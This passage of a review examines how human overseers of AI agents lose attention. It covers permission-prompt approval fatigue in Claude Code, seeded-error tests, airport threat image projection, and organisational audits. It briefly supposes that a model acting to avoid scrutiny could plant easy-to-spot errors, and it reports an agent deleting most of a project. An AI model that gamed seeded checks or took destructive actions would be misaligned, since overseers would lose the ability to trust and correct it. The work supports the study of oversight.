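The researchers did find a subtler change. They used a small language model to place each comment on a map of meanings, where similar sentences lie close together. Each person's later comments were further from their earlier ones than when the same comments were split at random (an average distance of 0.444 compared with 0.330). People's comments shifted in different directions, so the change disappears in the group average.

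Yu, Liu and Zhang propose this distance as a way to monitor habituation, but it could equally reflect a change of subject. Comments written in the same week often concern the same part of a program, and a reviewer who moves from the login page to the database will use different words. A classifier built on these distances correctly identified whether five consecutive comments came from the late half of a reviewer's record 66% of the time, while always guessing "late" was right 55% of the time. It also labelled about 62% of the early groups as late, and more than a third of the groups it labelled late were early.

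Changes in approval helped to predict later changes in how technical the comments were, but there was little sign of the reverse, which the researchers had hoped to find. Someone who waited for the language of the comments to deteriorate would therefore learn of the problem late, if at all.

Because both papers use the same 400 reviewers, the second doesn't independently confirm that approval rises with experience. It has the same gap as the first, and it states that the rate of defects after approval would be the cleanest test.

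### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

People review a pull request after the work is done. Many agents also ask for permission along the way, before they run a command or change a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the prompts.

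Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. Most commands that agents try to run are harmless, and an attentive user might approve even more of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They may read plans more carefully, but they also have more to disagree with in a plan. A user can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but has no reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

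Anthropic's experiment with a seeded error, a known mistake placed among ordinary cases, gives more evidence about attention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

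Even the early figure is very low, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. They were also using a test environment, where they would lose nothing if a file was destroyed, and they might have refused more often on their own computers.

Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5% either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who click quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether testers became worse at recognising danger or only more reluctant to object. The company also published the results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Still, the commands were designed to be clearly dangerous,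 so inattention is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge.

### How developers describe their own reviews

Developers give a more flattering account of their own reviewing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

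One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Another complained that reading every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third had three hours to deliver a piece of work and said they didn't read any of the code.

About 77% of respondents checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, but it can miss dangerous requests that look routine.

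Salerno and colleagues warn software companies not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some tools use a user's past decisions to determine which requests to allow automatically. If the user approved those requests out of fatigue or haste, the tool will keep allowing requests like them without asking.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they reviewed an agent's code and how closely they looked at seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, before approving them. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

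The distinction matters because an action can do damage that doesn't appear in the code. An agent might read a password file, send its contents elsewhere and still produce a working program, so a developer who reviewed the program line by line would find nothing wrong with it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many prompts they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most kinds of action without close review more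 often than other developers did. These are correlations in a volunteer sample, so they don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they give companies little reason to expect that telling staff about past accidents will make them read the prompts they approve.

The developers had trouble recognizing problems as well as paying attention. About half found it hard to spot problems in agent code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code. Most said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. A forcing step would add to the supervision work that they already find demanding.

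### Switched-off and uninformative prompts

Users can also remove the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules covered programs that can run almost any instruction, so they were about as permissive as having no check.

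*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. In 80 of them, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking permission. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

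These reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because people rarely post about an agent that behaved well. But they show that the choice is not always careless. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session and accepted the risk so they could get any work done. Others had put the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain its mistakes, but turned the sandbox off because it blocked so much legitimate work that they faced repeated requests to step outside it.

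In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine because many programs install themselves that way, but the file could contain any instructions. A developer could think hard about the command and still not know what it would do. Longer commands have the opposite problem of showing too much detail. Zhong and colleagues show one prompt where a user had to approve a dense line of code that only replaced a single word in a file.

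Adding a forcing question such as "what could go wrong?" to such a prompt would do little unless the user could also see the consequences. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and lists the altered files, so the user can review the actual effects before making them permanent. The user then makes fewer decisions, with better evidence for each. This doesn't work for everything. A leaked password can't be taken back, so their design still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

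### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage records suggest that people supervise AI differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes figures that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps at which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

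Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a rising approval rate can be misleading, because it doesn't measure the supervision that users do by interrupting.

A less reassuring reading also fits the data. Users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse a command, so they may just be interrupting where they would once have refused. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The figures don't show how many interruptions caught an error, or how many errors passed without an interruption.

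In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers said they interrupted the agent most often because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may therefore be good at keeping an agent on course without being good at stopping a dangerous action. Interruptions can also come too late, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it.

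The practice that these studies describe is already changing. In recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. The user sees far fewer prompts, and those that appear are more likely to deserve attention, which should ease the problem of rare targets. But no person is asked about the dangerous actions that the second model lets through. In Anthropic's test, the second model missed 11% of the planted commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

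### The missing long trial

A limited search of computer science preprints found no trial that measured a forcing step over repeated sessions or weeks. One may exist in the medical or human-factors literature, where researchers use other names for the technique. In one of the closest recent comparisons of forcing designs, Ghosh and colleagues asked people about the assumptions behind an AI's writing plan. That experiment lasted about an hour.

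Two of the scalable-oversight experiments ran for longer, but neither shows whether reviewers habituate to an intervention. Recchia and colleagues had all their freelancers record a first estimate, so there was no comparison group. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters quotes stopped helping in a later round, but the raters' growing skill could explain that without habituation.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some of them wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do, which resembles a forcing step because it makes people think before a request arrives. Those rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than asking people to approve each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants chose "ask me" for most of the rules, which returned those decisions to the kind of prompt people tend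 to approve, and most of the overreaching actions then went ahead because a person had approved them.

Repeated use of AI might also weaken the skill that a commitment-first protocol needs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people judged news more accurately with an AI's help, but relied on it more as the study went on and did not learn to detect false stories themselves. It also cites research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. Requiring people to answer first could slow such a decline by keeping them in practice, or their first answers could become careless guesses as their skills fade. Finding out which happens would require a study that follows the same people for months.

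A step that takes 15 seconds adds little time to an experiment with 26 questions, but it would take 50 minutes a day for a developer who answers 200 prompts. Participants in an experiment can't turn the step off, whereas most Claude Code users have turned off at least some of the prompts they already had. A long trial would therefore need to keep counting the people who disabled the step, along with the errors they missed afterwards. If it measured only the people who kept using the step, the step could look effective because everyone who disliked it had turned it off.

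## Field evidence on countering habituation

Computer users dismiss security warnings for years, and airport screeners may inspect hundreds of bags in a shift. Researchers have followed both groups for weeks or years, much longer than any cognitive forcing trial described so far. Their results are the closest available evidence on whether a repeated check can keep people's attention.

### Warnings that change their appearance

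People begin to tune out a warning almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual-processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed each time, a design the researchers call polymorphic.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested whether that advantage lasts. They scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements for about half an hour a day over five days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half always looked the same, and the other half alternated between a warning symbol, a red background and two animations. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight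 but still declined over the five days. The decline was slower for the changing warnings.

Participants also had to rate how severe each warning was, which resembles answering a forcing question, but their attention still fell. Everyone gave the ratings, so the experiment can't show whether attention would have fallen faster without them.

The second experiment measured behavior. Students visited an app store on their own phones every weekday for three weeks, and installed and ranked three apps each day. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. Of the 134 who started, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results.

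| | Rejected risky apps at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students knew which permissions to reject, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline. But they may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. Vance and colleagues reply that ignoring warnings was equally harmless for both groups, yet one group stayed much more careful. This is good evidence that changing the warnings' appearance helped, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining decline came from habituation and how much from students reasonably concluding that the apps were safe.

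Each student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission. A developer supervising an AI agent might answer that many prompts in a morning and find nothing wrong with any of them. A new colour or animation also adds no information about what a command would do. Designers could instead vary the content of a forcing question, asking about the evidence one day and the worst outcome the next, but neither experiment tested this.

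### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airports use a different method, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this typically happens with 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictitious. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the inserted image. The machine also tells screeners when they have missed an inserted image.

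The idea of inserting fictitious targets predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One Year Later* traces it to proposals for radar operators and factory inspectors that were already common by 1964. In airport screening, fictitious weapons make targets less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and they give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide. They are also used to measure performance, and European rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

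Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To check whether the scores predicted detection of real threats, they compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners whose detection rate on the fictitious weapons was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For an average screener, that would mean an increase from 79% to about 85%.

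So the scores identify better screeners, but they don't show that inserting fictitious weapons improves anyone's performance, because the study had no comparison group that worked without them. Detection of the fictitious weapons rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't separate greater skill from familiarity with the images. The average screener saw 345 insertions every half-year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year.

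Screeners could also learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon. Some have reported noticing a threat because it looked artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 professional screeners a simulated task with 600 of these images. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the weapons instead of 11.7%.

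The choice of bags mattered more, because the machine often put weapons into nearly empty bags or trays, where they were easy to see. A real attacker would probably choose a full bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simple images, the detection rate fell by about ten points. An airport that relied on its average score would overestimate how many real weapons its staff would find.

### How many seeded errors a reviewer needs

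The equivalent for AI oversight is to seed errors among a model's real outputs. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, each person saw only one seeded error, which is enough to estimate how a large group performs but gives almost no information about any individual.

Suppose a reviewer catches a proportion *p* of seeded errors. To estimate *p* to within *w* in either direction with 95% confidence, the number of errors needed is roughly

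n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w².

| True catch rate | Errors needed for ±10 points | Errors needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

It takes more seeded errors to tell whether a reviewer is getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of errors the reviewer catches, you would need about 80 seeded errors before the fall and another 80 after it.

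These numbers are realistic only for people who make many small decisions. At the airport's insertion rate of 2.9%, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would see about six seeded errors daily and reach 62 in just over two weeks. But half of the GitHub reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied wrote 17 reviews or fewer in seven months. At the same insertion rate, someone who wrote 17 reviews in that time would see one seeded error every 14 months.

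The airport data give similar numbers for ranking people. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a first impression and took an average of 125 insertions per screener. Decisions with consequences for the individual ideally need 0.9, which took 481. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

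kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

so quadrupling its length raises 0.7 to about 0.9. The requirement also grew as screeners improved, because their scores bunched together near the top. By the last half-year, 0.9 would have taken 728 insertions, more than any screener saw.

To measure false alarms, a test also needs outputs known to be correct. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test, in which experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They noticed more often when the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it had missed something that was (40%).

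Seeding also changes the reviewer's job. If a model errs in 1% of cases and a company seeds errors in another 2.9%, about three quarters of the errors the reviewer sees are tests. Reviewers may then stay alert because they expect to find something, or they may come to treat every error as a test. The software must also block any planted error that a reviewer approves, since a planted command that deletes files would do real damage if it ran. When a reviewer catches a planted error, the original output still needs a review, just as the screener has to look at the bag again.

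### Errors that resemble the model's own

Airport staff know what a gun looks like, but seeding errors into a stronger model's work requires knowing what that model's mistakes look like, including those nobody has noticed yet.

Even ordinary errors are hard to plant well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors spread over ten research papers. The errors in the first set were so basic that existing models found them immediately. Creating good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing.

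A model's own errors may be even harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make mistakes unlike those of people, which reviewers may struggle to identify. Training on human feedback makes this worse, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Seeded errors invented by a person will tend to be the kind people think of. A reviewer could therefore catch 80% of the seeded errors but only 20% of the model's real ones, and the company would record only the 80% rate.

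Companies could partly work around this in several ways. They could reuse real errors that came to light later, though these include only errors that someone was able to find. They could ask the model to plant errors, but it would produce only mistakes it can recognise, and a model acting to avoid scrutiny could make them easy to spot. They could also use work that a computer can check. If a model writes ten versions of a program and thorough tests reject two, a company could show reviewers those two, which contain the model's natural errors, without the test results. This would still reveal little about tasks that have no such tests, where human review matters most.

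### Interrupting only some decisions

A forcing step that appears less often should take longer to become routine. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which delays depended on the user's trust in the AI. When trust was above 8 out of 10, users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before making a final decision. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, users saw a ten-second "AI is thinking" message meant to stop them from dismissing good advice, but it didn't help.

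Trust in a very accurate model would probably stay above 8 most of the time, so a rule based on trust would trigger the pause on nearly every decision and no longer be selective.

A more ambitious method learns when to interrupt. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 142 people make decisions about prescribing exercise while software gave them one of four kinds of help at random, including an explanation without a recommendation and a recommendation shown only on request. The researchers then used Q-learning to estimate from these records how much each kind of help was worth in different situations, taking into account factors including the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. For each new decision, the software chose the help with the highest estimated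 value.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy led to significantly better decisions than the alternatives. It worked for people with both high and low need for cognition, and people and AI together did better than either alone. A version trained to help people learn the task produced more learning than the accuracy version only among people with low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

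Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with low need for cognition seldom asked for help when it was available on request, so they often got no answer at all. An average over all participants would hide this.

Selective forcing could save a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and a warning signal selects 100 outputs that contain seven of the errors. A 15-second step on those 100 takes 25 minutes, compared with more than four hours for all 1,000. Errors are also common enough among the selected outputs (7%) for reviewers to expect them. But the other three errors are among the 900 outputs that the software has implicitly marked as safe. If they are the model's confident mistakes, as in the fact-checking system that Jain and colleagues built, selective forcing directs attention away from the worst errors. Training the software also requires cases with known answers,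 which are scarce when the model is better than the people who would supply them.

### Accountability and rotation

Managers can also try to make people more careful by holding them responsible. Much of the research comes from aviation. In *Automation*, Skitka measured overreliance on a computer aid in a simple flight simulation with 80 students. Half had an aid that announced events but missed six out of 100. On average, these students overlooked 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid overlooked 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, the students who had it followed an average of 3.92, although they knew that their other instruments were always right.

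The evidence that accountability reduces such errors is mixed. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited in a thesis by Wilkins, people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a later test with professional pilots in a flight simulator, where making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis, and conscientious pilots may be both more careful and more likely to say they feel accountable. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a reminder of legal responsibility also had no effect.

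Professionals may already feel as responsible as they are going to. Accountability could also make them reject good work to protect themselves.

Rotation is common, but there is little evidence for any particular schedule. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a dissertation, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which working screeners' detection rate fell by 2% in the first ten minutes when the workload was high, and faster after that. In the app-store experiment, a day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app, though the effect was significant only on a one-sided test.

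Breaks therefore probably help tired reviewers pay attention. None of these studies tested moving reviewers of AI work between projects. Doing so would bring in someone who hasn't yet learned to trust the agent, but that person would also know less about the project and might miss errors the previous reviewer would have recognised.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

These measures assume the overseer has the skill to judge the work and only needs to stay alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes that skill too.

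Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users who no longer do the work lose their intuition for it, and beginners may never develop that intuition.

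They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review harder still.

It's a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on pilots and other operators is long established, but much of the evidence on AI agents comes from developers' own accounts and small early studies. None of it comes from studies that followed people supervising agents for months and measured whether they became worse at finding errors. The predicted feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it from start to finish. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate,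 while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Their remedies, some of them already tested, include commitment-first steps, breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and seeded errors, where a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. They also make two new proposals, which are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. They haven't tested the full package, and they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

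### Monitoring the whole organisation

Another response is to depend less on any individual's alertness. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn that hospitals can't rely on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe, and suggest ways to design systems that help doctors stay watchful.

Pooling results across reviewers gives a more reliable estimate than scoring each person. If each of 50 reviewers sees five seeded errors a month, the organisation has 250, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about five percentage points. Five errors are far too few to judge one person, because a reviewer who catches 80% in the long run would miss two or more of them about a quarter of the time. Pooling would also ease the worry about surveillance, because managers wouldn't need individual scores.

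An organisation can also audit outputs that reviewers have already approved. If 1% are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output. A specialist could spend an hour on each, which no reviewer with a queue can do. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance, so audits are much better at finding common problems than rare disasters. They also come too late for irreversible actions, which still need a check beforehand.

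Monitoring still requires skill. Somebody has to decide whether an audited output is wrong, and nobody could do that at a hospital where every doctor had forgotten how to read a scan without AI. But the hospital could keep a small group in practice by having them read some scans unaided every week, which would be far easier than keeping every reviewer alert on every case.
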